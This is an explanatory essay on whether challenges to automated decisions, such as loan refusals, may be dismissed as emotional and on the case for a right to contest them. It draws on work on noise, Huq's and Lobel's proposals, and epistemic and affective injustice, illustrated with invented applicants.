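# Dismissing challenges to AI decisions as emotional, and the case for a right to contest them

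## Automated decisions and the ways people challenge them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes with little or no human input. Banks use such decisions to grant or refuse loans, employers to screen job applications, insurers to approve medical treatment, and public agencies to set benefits. The person a decision concerns is the decision subject. Any objection she raises is a challenge, and a formal challenge is an appeal. Supporters of automation often describe computer systems as more dispassionate than the people they replace. This description can make a heated objection look like a loss of self-control by the decision subject rather than a sign of a possible mistake by the system.

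A person can sign a decision letter without having made the decision. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on government AI systems, gives the example of an applicant with a credit score of 580 at an office that may lend only to people who score above 580. The loan officer who writes "denied" adds nothing to the decision. Human involvement counts for more when the person looks at the case before the decision takes effect, understands the system's limits and has the authority to depart from its output. These are roughly the tests in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Under that guidance, a personnel manager who reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness has made the decision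 herself.

### From a fixed rule to a language model

The simplest automated decisions apply a rule that people wrote in advance. For example, an agency programs its eligibility criteria for a benefit, or an employer programs a filter that rejects applicants who lack a required licence. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) describe two other forms in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness. Both use machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from examples. In the first, the program learns to imitate human judgement, as an essay grader does when it learns from teachers' marks on earlier essays. Such a grader can reproduce the marks quite well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which is a poor test of whether an essay's argument is coherent. In the second, the program learns from outcomes. It finds which facts about past borrowers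 were associated with repayment, for instance, and uses the same facts about a new applicant to calculate a score.

The ICO uses the word "decision" more narrowly. When a payment system rejects a type of card that a business does not accept, the ICO's guidance treats the decision as the business's and the system as merely carrying it out. The broader usage is more helpful for discussing challenges, because a benefit rule that a programmer coded wrongly can harm a person as much as a bad score.

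A language model is a program that learns from large quantities of text to produce text of its own. A lender can give it the application, the bank statements, the correspondence and the written lending policy, and get back a recommendation with reasons, which was not possible with the older systems. The model needs no fixed fields, so it can take in a circumstance that no form anticipated. It also takes in the applicant's tone. Sometimes the model only writes a summary for an official, but an official who reads nothing else knows the case only as the model presented it. The problem of the 580 score then returns in a form that is harder to see.

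### How a score becomes a yes or a no

Teresa Holm, an invented applicant, is a self-employed gardener who asks an online lender for $9,000 to replace her van. The lender wants to know whether she will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. It does have her income, her debts and her payment history, and from these its model estimates a 0.73 probability that she will. The lender approves applicants above 0.80, so it refuses her. (The two figures come from Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, who points out that exact scores permit exact tests of a kind that human judgement rarely allows.)

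Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the step from score to decision as a formula:

decision = 1 (approve) if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 (refuse) otherwise.

Here x̃ is the information the lender holds about the applicant, which may be inaccurate. The model's estimate from that information is p̂, and τ is the threshold.

The lender might have set its threshold at 0.80 because it earns $20 on every $100 loan that is repaid and loses $80 on every default. If p is the probability of repayment, lending is then profitable on average only when 20p > 80(1 − p), or p > 0.80. At the model's score of 0.73 for Holm, the lender would lose an average of about $7 per $100 lent. But people chose the threshold, and a lender with cheaper funds or more tolerance for losses could have chosen 0.70 and lent to Holm on the same score. Freiesleben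 and colleagues call the choice of threshold an ethical one because it determines how many mistakes of each kind the decision-maker will accept.

If the model's estimates are accurate, about 730 of every 1,000 applicants with Holm's score would have repaid, but the lender refuses all 1,000. A refusal can therefore follow the lender's policy and still be a mistake about the applicant.

### An angry letter with four objections in it

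The lender's letter gives two reasons, high debt relative to income and recent missed payments. Holm replies the same evening that the company ought to be ashamed, that a machine that has never met her has called her a deadbeat, and that whoever signed the letter is a coward. Among the insults, she raises four objections, each a different ground for a challenge.

Holm first says that a recorded fact is wrong, because the file shows a $6,000 car loan as outstanding and she paid it off two years ago. This is the easiest ground to check because the lender only has to look at the closing statement, correct the entry and rerun the calculation. Correcting the error may not change the result. If the new score is 0.84, the lender should reverse the refusal. If it is 0.78, the lender's policy still excludes her, even though she was right about the loan.

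She also says that the lender misapplied its own rule. Its policy is to average a self-employed person's income over twelve months, but the software used only January, when gardeners earn little. The January figure is accurate, but the software used it wrongly. Such errors arise when programmers turn a policy into code. Barocas and colleagues note that programmers make plain mistakes and, where the policy is vague, fill the gaps with judgement calls that nobody authorised them to make. A learned score has no written rule to compare with the code. The nearest equivalent error is an estimate that the facts do not support, perhaps because the developers trained the model on inaccurate or irrelevant data.

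Holm did miss the payments, but she missed them in the weeks after she broke her hip, and she has since paid them all. Here she objects that the decision left out a relevant circumstance, which the application form had no box for. Barocas and colleagues describe an extreme case from a system that assessed sick people for state-provided care. It had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered none for an amputee.

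Any prediction from past cases leaves something out. A careful driver with a red sports car pays a high premium if her insurer looks only at the car. She wants the insurer to consider her driving record as well. The insurer would compare that record with other drivers' records, so the result would still be a generalisation, but a finer one. Decision-makers reasonably reply that they cannot collect every relevant fact about everybody, and that collecting some facts would be intrusive. This reply is weaker when an applicant offers the fact herself, with almost no burden on anyone.

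Holm's last objection is that the rule is unjust. The model marks down people from her neighbourhood because many borrowers there have defaulted, and she thinks a lender should not hold her neighbours' debts against her. She does not dispute her address or the default rate, and she may accept that together they have some predictive value.

This ground differs from the others in who can act on it. A loan officer can delete the car loan but has no power to rewrite the scoring policy. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws lessons from administrative law, includes among its design choices whether people may contest the decision rules as well as their own result. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes over the rules and hold decision-makers to the standards they already profess. They expect individuals and organisations to settle most disputes by negotiation. If someone shows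 that an organisation broke its standards, and it remains committed to them, it should give way. This is a sensible approach to arguing with a lender, but it doesn't help someone who objects to the standards themselves.

### The anger is a separate matter

The insults in Holm's letter make her four objections neither stronger nor weaker. The same insults wouldn't help someone whose file was accurate and complete, and a courteous letter can also be groundless. The lender can learn from her anger how she feels about the refusal, but it still has to look up the car loan.

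Complaint handlers have made this separation for some time. The NSW Ombudsman handles complaints about public bodies in New South Wales. Its *Understanding the approach and framework*, part of a manual, advises staff to manage a person's behaviour separately from the issue she raises, and to allocate resources by the merits of the complaint. It also warns against labelling people "difficult", because the label affects how other staff treat them. Another chapter, *When does conduct become unreasonable?*, adds that a strong reaction may be proportionate to what the person has lost, but that threats and aggression are never acceptable. So the lender may end an abusive phone call and ask Holm to put everything in writing.

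Part of the trouble is that "unreasonable" can describe either an argument or a person's conduct. If a claim is unreasonable because it has no evidence behind it, that is a proper reason to reject it. Unreasonable conduct, such as shouting, is a reason to set limits on the conduct. Emotional dismissal means refusing to consider what a person says because of the feeling with which she says it. Someone who does this treats unreasonable conduct as if it made the argument unreasonable. A lender that checks all four of Holm's objections and rejects them has not dismissed her in this sense, even if its reply is curt.

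### Contesting a decision and asking for something else

In her letter, Holm demands that the lender change its decision. She could have made other requests, and the different kinds are easy to confuse, partly because people often make several at once.

| Request | What Holm would write | What she has if the lender agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "Tell me how and why you refused me." | An account of the refusal, which stands |
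| Human review | "Have a person look at this again." | Reconsideration by someone with the information and authority to change the result |
| Opt-out | "I do not want a computer to decide." | A decision by a human, with no finding on whether the computer was wrong |
| Recourse | "What should I change before I apply again?" | Advice for a later application; the refusal stands |
| Contest | "This refusal is wrong. Change it." | An answer to her objection from someone able to change the refusal |

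Stewart says an explanation addresses why a decision came out as it did, while a contest addresses whether it was correct. A person told "your debts are too high" may understand the refusal but have no way to test it, even if the total includes a car loan that no longer exists. A contest doesn't always need an explanation either. Holm, for example, already knows that her hip is broken. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that an explanation may help someone contest a decision under Article 22 of European data protection law, but is not a precondition for doing so.

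Recourse differs most from contest, although both aim to get a rejected applicant the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, because the applicant accepts the refusal as sound and asks what to do next. A contest looks back at the refusal and is adversarial, because she believes it contains an error that the lender may not want to find. The two also require different information. "You would have got the loan with $5,000 more income" may help her apply again next year, but it gives her no grounds to challenge this refusal if the lender has her income right. To contest the refusal as unjust, she would want to know whether a different race or age would have changed the result, and she cannot change either before applying again. Advice on recourse can even mislead her by suggesting that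 the fault lies with her.

Huang and Grote also distinguish contesting a decision from justifying the system as a whole. A lender that answers Holm by citing its model's excellent record across all applicants has defended the model, but the car loan is still on her file. They separate evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. The closing statement for the car loan is already enough to start a review, but whether it is enough to overturn the decision depends on the new score.

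Human review is the usual way to decide a contest, and many people treat the two as the same thing. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed public submissions to a discussion paper on AI. They found no agreement on what contestability is, though most submissions called for the same processes as for human decisions, with an emphasis on human review. But a reviewer can reread the same faulty file and confirm the refusal without addressing what Holm wrote. An opt-out carries a similar risk, because a human who makes a new decision may start from the same credit record.

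### Two questions and three positions

Holm's letter raises the questions of whether the lender may dismiss her challenge as emotional and whether she should have a right to contest the refusal. Such a right would entitle her to object, to have someone who can change the decision consider her objection, and to get an answer.

One position is that AI systems decide without feeling and therefore more fairly or accurately than people (the dispassion claim), so an upset applicant's protest is a weak reason to doubt the result. A second is that people with legitimate grounds often sound upset, and that calling them emotional is an easy way to avoid finding out whether they are right. A third is that decision subjects should have a right to contest, so that a hearing does not depend on the goodwill of whoever receives the complaint. These positions can be combined. For example, someone can believe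 that the lender's model makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers did and still want Holm to have a way to get the car loan off her file.

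## The case for an unemotional decision-maker

People praised dispassionate decisions long before computers could make them. They first praised written laws, and later the officials who applied them, because a ruler or judge who follows his feelings can help his friends and punish his enemies. Supporters of automated decisions now make much the same argument for software.

### From written laws to impersonal officials

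In the third book of his *Politics*, Aristotle considers whether the best man or the best laws should rule a city. One argument he gives for the laws is that law is "intellect without desire", whereas passion can distort the judgement of even the best ruler. Sadler (2012), in *Aneu Orexeōs Nous*, argues that the phrase misrepresents Aristotle when quoted alone. People write, interpret and apply the laws, and they bring their feelings with them. Aristotle thought education could shape those feelings to work with reason, so he did not want to get rid of them. He also accepted that laws are general and that someone must judge the cases they do not settle.

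Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, applies the same distrust of passion to the courtroom. He compares moving a judge to anger, envy or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He wants the laws to settle as many points as they can, partly because legislators have time to think, while judges decide at short notice. Legislators also make general rules for future cases, whereas jurors have particular people in front of them, and friendship or hatred may cloud their view of the truth. But he leaves the judge to decide whether something happened, since no legislator can know that in advance. He also approves of courts that forbid irrelevant talk. Such a court would stop Holm from calling anyone a coward, but it would still have to find out whether she had paid off the car loan.

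In *Bureaucracy*, published soon after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber took the ideal from law and applied it to administration. In a fully developed bureaucracy, officials follow calculable rules "without regard for persons". Their work excludes love, hatred and everything else that cannot be calculated. Weber finds such an office faster and more precise than older forms of administration, and likens the difference to that between a machine and production by hand. He contrasts the official with the lord of earlier times, who acted from sympathy, favour or gratitude, so that anyone with no claim on the lord's gratitude would have done better with the official.

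Weber also saw drawbacks to impersonal administration. Bureaucracy can make it harder to handle a case as its circumstances require, and he thought that people without property gained little from formal equality before the law. He also thought that popular feeling about a particular case would conflict with cool, rule-bound administration. Yet his classic model of bureaucracy includes a way to challenge decisions. Among its basic features is a hierarchy of offices in which people can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one.

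The historians Lorraine Daston, Peter Galison and Theodore Porter studied a related ideal, mechanical objectivity. Drawing on their work, Schenk (2025) defines it in *Heartless Rulez!* as the impersonal application of standardised rules, without personal interpretation. Examples include scientific photographs and modern accounting methods, though nobody achieves the ideal completely. People who hold it judge a procedure fair if it is consistent, and they see special treatment as the main danger. Under the opposing ideal, empathic understanding, a fair decision-maker understands what was unusual about a person's situation. In Schenk's survey experiment with 793 students in Switzerland, both ideals affected how acceptable the students found AI as a judge in criminal courts.

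### The argument from noise

The modern argument for the dispassion claim has four steps:

1. Different people decide like cases differently, and so does the same person on different days.
2. The feelings of the decision-maker are one cause.
3. A system that gives feelings no weight will decide like cases alike.
4. This is fairer, especially to people who plead badly or do not plead at all.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) present evidence in *Noise* that like cases get different decisions. They define noise as variability in judgements that should be identical. For example, two doctors may give identical patients different diagnoses, two judges in the same courthouse may give different sentences for the same crime, or the outcome of a customer's complaint to a company may depend on which employee handles it.

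*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarises the book's three types of noise. Level noise is a difference in average severity. At Holm's lender, for example, one loan officer might approve 60% of a set of applications while a colleague approves 40% of them. Pattern noise is a difference in how officers judge particular cases. Two officers might approve the same number of applicants, but one is easy on tradespeople and hard on students, while the other is the reverse. Occasion noise is inconsistency in one officer's own decisions, such as when she refuses an application on Monday that she would have approved on Wednesday.

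An average can hide errors in individual decisions. A review of the book *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books gives the example of two offenders who should each get five years in prison but get three and seven, so the average is correct even though both sentences are wrong.

The evidence that feeling causes noise is more limited. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) write in a newspaper essay, *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, that a judge's mood, fatigue and even the weather have "modest but detectable effects" on decisions. They also write that some judges are generally more severe than others. This source of noise requires no strong feeling, so two calm judges can still give sentences that differ by years. The noise argument therefore supports fixed rules more strongly than it supports a lack of emotion, and the two are easy to confuse because a computer program usually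 has both.

American sentencing law shows that fixed rules can make decisions more consistent. Federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which the law professor Aziz Huq calls a very elementary algorithm in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). After the Supreme Court let judges depart from the guidelines in 2005, differences between judges rose sharply, and in some jurisdictions almost doubled. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew. However, people applied the guidelines, and no computer had to make the decision. An organisation can also reduce noise among its staff without replacing them. *Book Review*, on the London School of Economics blog USApp, mentions two methods from *Noise*: a noise audit, in which several people judge the same cases to show how far they differ, and assigning a case to a bench of judges.

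A scoring program produces the same score every time it is given the same entries, and it costs little enough to use on millions of cases. Having three loan officers review every loan for a $9,000 van would be expensive.

### Two applicants with the same file

Dale Pruitt and Ines Marek, also invented, each ask Holm's lender for a $5,000 loan. Their incomes, debts and payment histories are identical, and each missed two payments in March because of a hospital stay. Based on the application form, the lender's model gives both a 0.78 probability of repayment, just below the 0.80 threshold. Each also sends a letter. Marek writes, "I was in hospital in March," while Pruitt describes the ward at night, his daughter's questions and his shame when the bank returned a payment.

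Suppose a loan officer reads both letters and may adjust a score by up to 0.05. Pruitt's letter moves her, so she raises his score from 0.78 to 0.82 and approves his loan. She leaves Marek's score at 0.78 and refuses her a loan. Both letters gave the officer the same fact, so Pruitt gained the 0.04 because of how he presented it. If 0.78 was the right estimate for both, the lender will lose an average of $2 per $100 it lends him (20 × 0.78 − 80 × 0.22 = −2).

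If the lender uses the model alone, it refuses both. Pruitt is worse off than he was with the officer, but he never had a better claim than Marek. People who write moving letters tend to have had more education, more time, or a friend who writes well. Others are too ill or ashamed to write anything. An officer who responds to eloquence puts them at a disadvantage, though she may feel she is only being kind. This is the best part of the case for an unemotional decision-maker, because it is based on concern for the weaker party and doesn't assume that emotional people are dishonest.

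The same reasoning protects people whose pleas cause offense. An officer annoyed by Holm's letter could lower her score as easily as this officer raised Pruitt's.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq considers whether people should have a right to a human decision when the state gives or refuses them a benefit, or uses force against them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation seems to offer such a right. People design every system and choose its training data, so Huq takes the right to mean that a person must be involved after the system produces its result. He tests several possible justifications and finds that none supports a general right.

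The first is accuracy. American courts judge a procedure's accuracy over many cases and have not promised each person a correct result. Huq thinks machine predictions will often be more accurate than human ones by that standard. He cites a study of people arraigned for domestic violence, in which 20% of those whom judges released reoffended. The researchers estimated that machine predictions could reduce this to 10%.

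Huq also doubts the common assumption that a human decision respects dignity better. A claimant may have to watch a hurried official look over her failings, and the official may dislike her. A welfare applicant who expects contempt might prefer an impersonal computer program. Some applicants may hope for mercy from a human, but Huq replies that nobody can have a right to mercy because it is discretionary.

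The hardest case for him is Catherine Taylor's, which he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case seems to show that everyone in her position should be able to reach such a person.

Huq answers that we should look at all the decisions a right of review would produce, including the bad ones. Reviewers can introduce errors as well as remove them, and he cites studies in which officials made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. He expects wealth, social class and knowledge of the system to predict who appeals, rather than the strength of their grounds. He imagines a group of "Elizabeth Taylors" whom the system correctly refused and who appeal anyway. A reviewer has no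 easy way to tell them from the Catherines, and when an Elizabeth wins, she gets a benefit that a needier person could have had. Pruitt and Marek's problem returns at the appeal stage, because people who are better at pleading their case get another chance to do it.

Huq tentatively proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. By his definition, a tool is well calibrated if it doesn't rely on flawed training data and otherwise meets its industry's usual performance standards. He adds that lawyers still need to work out what due process, privacy and equality require of such a tool. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly. They call a lending model calibrated if, for example, about 73% of the applicants it scores at 0.73 repay.

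Huq limits the proposal to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and for which it has enough past data to predict something measurable. He would not use machines for ethical judgements, questions of cause, or tasks where nobody has a good measure of the outcome. He mentions that the automated evaluation of teachers has been criticised for this last reason.

Huq's definition works better for some errors than for others. If developers trained a model on bad data, everyone it scores has a complaint. But unless the industry's standards also cover the records that go into the model, Holm's lender could meet the definition and still refuse her for a debt she has paid. This matters because Taylor's problem was also a mistake about one person.

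### Automation rights

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) goes further than Huq. She proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. Under her proposal, the law would forbid human intervention in some circumstances. She complains that lawmakers keep requiring a person to take part in important decisions but have written virtually no rules that require automation, even where it is safer or more consistent.

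Lobel thinks this is a double standard. Critics list the failures of AI without asking how often people fail at the same task. She would compare the two on six counts:

- performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- the number of people each can serve
- how far others can understand the decision
- how easily others can trace and detect failures
- the prospects for improvement
- who is liable for mistakes

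Lobel's clearest precedent comes from aviation. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Pilots therefore give up the controls when the risk is high, and passengers accept it. She also cites a proposal closer to Holm's situation, that states should automatically clear the criminal records of eligible people without requiring them to apply. This would help people who would never have filed the paperwork.

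The aviation example applies only in part to other decisions. Everyone agrees that two aircraft should not collide and can see whether they did. But a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In such cases it is much harder to show that the machine does better, and Lobel's duty to automate applies only after someone has shown this.

Lobel also argues that people resist AI because they prefer what they already have, feel losses more than gains, distrust whatever seems artificial and overrate their own judgement. In experiments, patients gave up better care to have a human decide. Lobel calls such preferences irrational and wants the law to help correct them, along with the opposite fault of adoring algorithms. She may well be right about someone who objects to any decision by a computer, but her explanation doesn't answer someone who objects that the computer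 has the wrong debt. An organisation that has learned to expect irrational aversion may be tempted to treat the second person like the first.

### What follows for challenges

Neither Huq nor Lobel asks anyone to disregard evidence of a mistake, but they disagree with supporters of individual appeals about how best to find mistakes. Huq wants the law to give agencies an incentive to correct faulty tools, and he favours frequent audits because individual complaints may be too erratic a safeguard. Lobel includes the detection of failures among her points of comparison, so by her own test a system whose errors stay hidden compares less favourably with a human.

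A good argument for audits over complaints is that audits can correct errors nobody reports. If a data supplier has failed to record 10,000 paid-off car loans, an audit that compares the lender's records with closing statements can correct them all. Complaints would correct only the records of people who noticed the error and had the energy to write. But an audit usually examines a sample. If the lender checks 500 of 100,000 files, Holm's has a 1 in 200 chance of being included. The lender may learn from the audit that 2% of its files contain a wrong debt without learning that hers is one of them. Holm already knows about her loan, and a supporter of audits has no reason to refuse her evidence.

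A cruder version of the dispassion claim gives a bad reason to dismiss a complaint as noise, namely that the system has no feelings and the person complaining plainly does. *Noise* uses the word for differences among decisions that should be the same, and an objection from a decision subject isn't that, whatever its tone. If two angry customers report the same error and only one gets it corrected, because a more patient employee took the call, the difference in outcome is noise. The remedy is to check every such report in the same way.

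The cruder version also contradicts its own principle. By that principle, Holm's anger should not count against her any more than Pruitt's distress should count in his favor. A lender that leaves her letter unread because it is rude has let a feeling affect the outcome, whereas Weber's official would have had to consider her case.

### From "unemotional" to "right"

Even the careful version infers that because the system decides without emotion, it decides consistently, and that its decisions are therefore more likely to be right. Each part of this inference can fail. A language model's input includes an applicant's tone as well as her facts, and only experiments, including those with AI judges, can show whether the tone affects its answer. Consistency is also not the same as correctness. Schenk distinguishes mechanical objectivity from both freedom from bias and reliability, which means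 repeatedly getting a correct result.

The arithmetic of error makes the difference plain. For any set of judgements,

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how widely they scatter. Take again the two offenders who should each get five years:

| Sentences in years | Bias | Noise | Average squared error |
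|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 and 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 and 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Removing noise helps if the bias stays small. A system that gives everyone six years is a clear improvement on the inconsistent judges, but one that gives everyone eight is worse than the judges, even though it is just as free of emotion. Because its decisions are consistent, people can find the error only by comparing them with the correct answer.

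The same is true of Pruitt and Marek. The example has so far assumed that 0.78 was the right estimate for both. Suppose instead that past borrowers who missed payments while in hospital nearly always repaid, and that a model which took this into account would have given both applicants 0.84. Under the lender's policy, both should then have received the loan. The officer who was moved by Pruitt's letter approved him and refused Marek, so she made one mistake. The lender that relied on the model alone treated the applicants identically and refused both, so it made two.

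## The objection that legitimate appeals get dismissed as emotional

Critics of automated decisions fear that staff will assume a system is accurate because it has no feelings, and that a distressed applicant has nothing useful to tell them. A system can be consistently wrong, and the people it refuses are often the first to notice, so an organisation that dismisses their complaints may miss its errors.

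### From "it has no feelings" to "she has no case"

The reasoning that worries these critics has five steps:

1. The system has no feelings and no stake in the decision.
2. The applicant has strong feelings and a large stake.
3. When the two disagree, the system is therefore more credible.
4. Her objection is a symptom of her disappointment and gives no reason to doubt the decision.
5. It therefore cannot count against the decision.

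Few people would state the argument this bluntly, but a busy complaints officer can get from step 1 to step 5 without noticing the steps between. The first two steps are usually true. The third does not follow from them, because something without emotions can still be inaccurate, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high.

Comparing a disinterested model with an interested applicant also leaves out the lender, which has its own stake in Holm's loan. The lender chose the model, pays the staff who handle complaints, and would rather not discover that it has been turning away good customers for a year. An officer who makes this comparison works for an interested party herself.

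The fourth step is mistaken because a person's reason for speaking doesn't determine whether she is right. Holm did write her letter out of disappointment, since she would not have written it if the lender had approved her. But someone who smells gas in her kitchen calls the gas company because she is frightened, and the engineer still has to check the pipes.

The last step is circular. Everyone who appeals a refusal wanted a different answer. If wanting one is enough to dismiss an objection as emotional, the lender can reject every objection without reading it, whether its model is wrong about one applicant in a thousand or one in three. It could then cite the lack of upheld complaints as evidence that the model works.

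A milder rule, under which the decision stands until the applicant shows that it is wrong, avoids the circular reasoning. Organisations need some default, and this one allows an applicant with good evidence to get the decision overturned. In practice, the rule becomes circular again if only the organisation holds the evidence that could reveal the mistake.

### Words that end a hearing

Feminist philosophers studied the fourth step in the 1980s and 1990s, in cases that didn't involve computers. Sue Campbell (1994), in *Being Dismissed*, examined how people use the words "bitter", "sentimental" and "emotional" to dismiss others. These words describe a person by how she expresses herself and imply that nobody need take her seriously any longer. Replying "You're just bitter" changes the subject from what happened to what is wrong with the speaker. Burrow (2005), in *The Political Structure of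 Emotion*, compares this to the way emotional abusers shift attention from an issue to how someone raised it.

Dismissing an appeal as emotional can also sound kind. Suppose Holm challenges a decision about her car loan, and a complaints officer answers, "I can see that you're very upset about our decision, and I'm sorry." Holm writes back two paragraphs on why anybody would be upset, and the officer thanks her for explaining. All three letters are about Holm's feelings, and nobody has looked up the loan.

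Campbell and Burrow agree that a person in Holm's place should not have to justify her feelings before she gets a hearing. But Burrow thinks Campbell's theory concedes too much to the people who dismiss such a person. In that theory, expressing an emotion requires someone to interpret it, so the listener may be at fault when the attempt fails. Burrow objects that if the interpretation helps determine which emotion it is, someone whose anger everybody reads as bitterness has not managed to be angry, and she cannot even accuse them of denying her anger. Burrow advises against arguing with the accuser about the emotion at all, because arguing accepts that the emotion is the topic.

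A person whose appeal is dismissed as emotional may in fact be emotional. Burrow discusses the philosopher Lynne McFall's view that bitterness is a justifiable response to losing an important and legitimate hope. A claimant who has written six letters about the same wrong entry may well be bitter, but their bitterness doesn't make the entry correct.

Marilyn Frye, who wrote about women's anger in the 1980s, used the term "uptake" for what a dismissed person fails to get. She adapted it from J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, in which a bet, for example, needs somebody to take it. Whitney, in *Anger Gaslighting and Affective Injustice*, develops the idea with the case of a woman who gets angry at a colleague's sexist joke and is told to lighten up. Her listener treats her mood as the problem instead of letting her anger direct his attention to the joke. Whitney distinguishes uptake from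 credibility, which concerns how seriously others take someone as a source of knowledge, so an officer could believe every word of Holm's letter and still dismiss it.

Giving uptake does not require agreement. An officer who opens the loan record because Holm is furious about it has given uptake to her anger, even if the record turns out to be correct.

Whitney is most concerned with people who persistently fail to get uptake. They may come to doubt their own anger, so that they feel it days late or mistake it for sadness. She cites the psychoanalyst Theo Dorpat on a "double whammy", in which someone denies what a person heard and then, when that person gets angry, tells her she has no sense of humour. A benefits office can do much the same by insisting that its records are right and then telling the claimant to calm down. If the claimant was right but gives up, nobody will correct the error.

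### When the computer outranks the witness

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term testimonial injustice for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, take an example from the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*. A teacher applies on behalf of Chris, a Black pupil at a mostly white school, for a scholarship meant for children of single parents who rent. Chris tells her that he has two parents and they own their home. "Sure you do," she says. The teacher means well and Chris might gain from her mistake, but she has wronged him by refusing to believe what he knows about his own family.

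Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, write the shortfall as a quantity:

credibility deficit = | r − c |

Here r is the speaker's reliability and c is the credibility she receives. If Holm is right about her debts nine times in ten and the lender treats her as right five times in ten, the deficit is 0.4. The formula measures the size of the gap, not its cause. Quaresmini and colleagues count such gaps as epistemic injustice when they are systematic and reflect prejudice about people's identity. An officer might give every applicant a credibility of 0.5 simply because she overrates computers. She would misjudge them all, but she would not be committing testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense.

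Symons and Alvarado apply the term more widely, to anyone low in a hierarchy whose superiors wrongly rank a data system above them. Their main case is Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with a model record of rehabilitation. The parole board denied him parole, citing his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company that owns COMPAS treats the weights of its inputs as trade secrets. Rodriguez compared his answers and score with those of other prisoners and worked out that one question had probably pushed his score up. His supervisor agreed and wrote to the prison system asking for a reassessment, but the score did not change. Symons and Alvarado admit that without the weights, nobody outside the company can tell whether Rodriguez had found the right question.

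The other case is invented and much milder. A university dean must decide whether to make a counter-offer to an art historian who may leave. Analytics software predicts that her departure will not affect the university's reputation, while the head of her department insists that it will. The department head knows that art historians value exhibition catalogues, which such software often misses, and care less than engineers do about citations. The dean accepts the software's prediction over the department head's judgment.

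Symons and Alvarado concede that if the software really did capture more of what mattered, the department head ought to defer to it, and the dean would have done him no harm as a knower. They also say the parole board, who understood COMPAS no better than Rodriguez did, suffered only a modest harm that they had taken on voluntarily. So they do not claim that a person's word should outweigh a computer's output. Whether the dean wronged the department head depends on whether he or the software was the better judge of art historians, and the dean never tried to find out. "Injustice" may still be the wrong word for a dean who trusts a bad tool. It fits Rodriguez's case better, because he lost his chance of parole and could not get the evidence he needed to argue back.

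### Anger can be apt and useless

Friends would probably tell Holm to calm down before writing to a lender, which may be good advice for getting a loan. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) asks what such advice misses. She begins with a 1965 Cambridge Union debate between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Baldwin said that enslaved people's unpaid labour had built the wealth of the American South. Buckley did not dispute the history but warned that anger about it would do Black Americans no good.

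Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse, but argues that it can still be a fitting response to what happened. If an unfaithful lover says "you shouldn't get angry, it will only make me cheat more", he gives his partner a second reason for anger. He is addressing the effects of her anger and ignoring her complaint about what he did.

A similar switch occurs at the fourth step of the feared reasoning. "Why is she angry?" can be a request for her reasons or for a cause of her anger. Someone who answers "because she's shrill" has given a cause and overlooks the possibility that she has a good reason.

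Srinivasan does not think that all anger is apt, and she repeats the point in an interview with Stephen Law (2026), also called *The Aptness of Anger*. Anger is apt only if there is a real moral violation, the angry person knows of it and is angry because of it, and her anger is in proportion. Raging for the rest of one's life over a white lie about one's cooking is out of proportion. If someone is angry about a wrong that never happened but had good grounds to believe it did, her anger is excusable but not apt.

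These conditions mean the lender can't use the aptness of Holm's anger as a shortcut for judging her objection. If Holm has misremembered and still owes the $6,000, her anger about that entry is excusable at best, so nobody can say whether it is apt before looking up the loan. Her anger could also be misplaced even when her objection is right, because a clerical slip that the lender corrects the next morning is hardly a moral violation.

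Srinivasan uses the term affective injustice for having to choose between apt anger and one's own interests. In the interview she adds that even a friend's sound, well-meant advice to hide one's anger can be part of the injustice. An applicant who has to write a gracious letter to get a false debt off her file faces a small version of this choice. She doesn't face it if the lender corrects false debts regardless of how people report them.

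### Reasons to be wary of an angry appellant

Martha Nussbaum is the best-known living critic of anger. In Srinivasan's summary, Nussbaum holds that angry people want the offender to suffer, either because they falsely believe this will undo the harm or because they want to lower the offender's standing, which she finds morally suspect. She makes an exception for what she calls transition-anger, which quickly turns from the wrong to preventing future ones. She also argues that anger alienates possible allies and aggravates conflict. Srinivasan answers that many angry people want recognition rather than revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to feel the pain the betrayal caused, but would take no satisfaction if the friend broke a leg.

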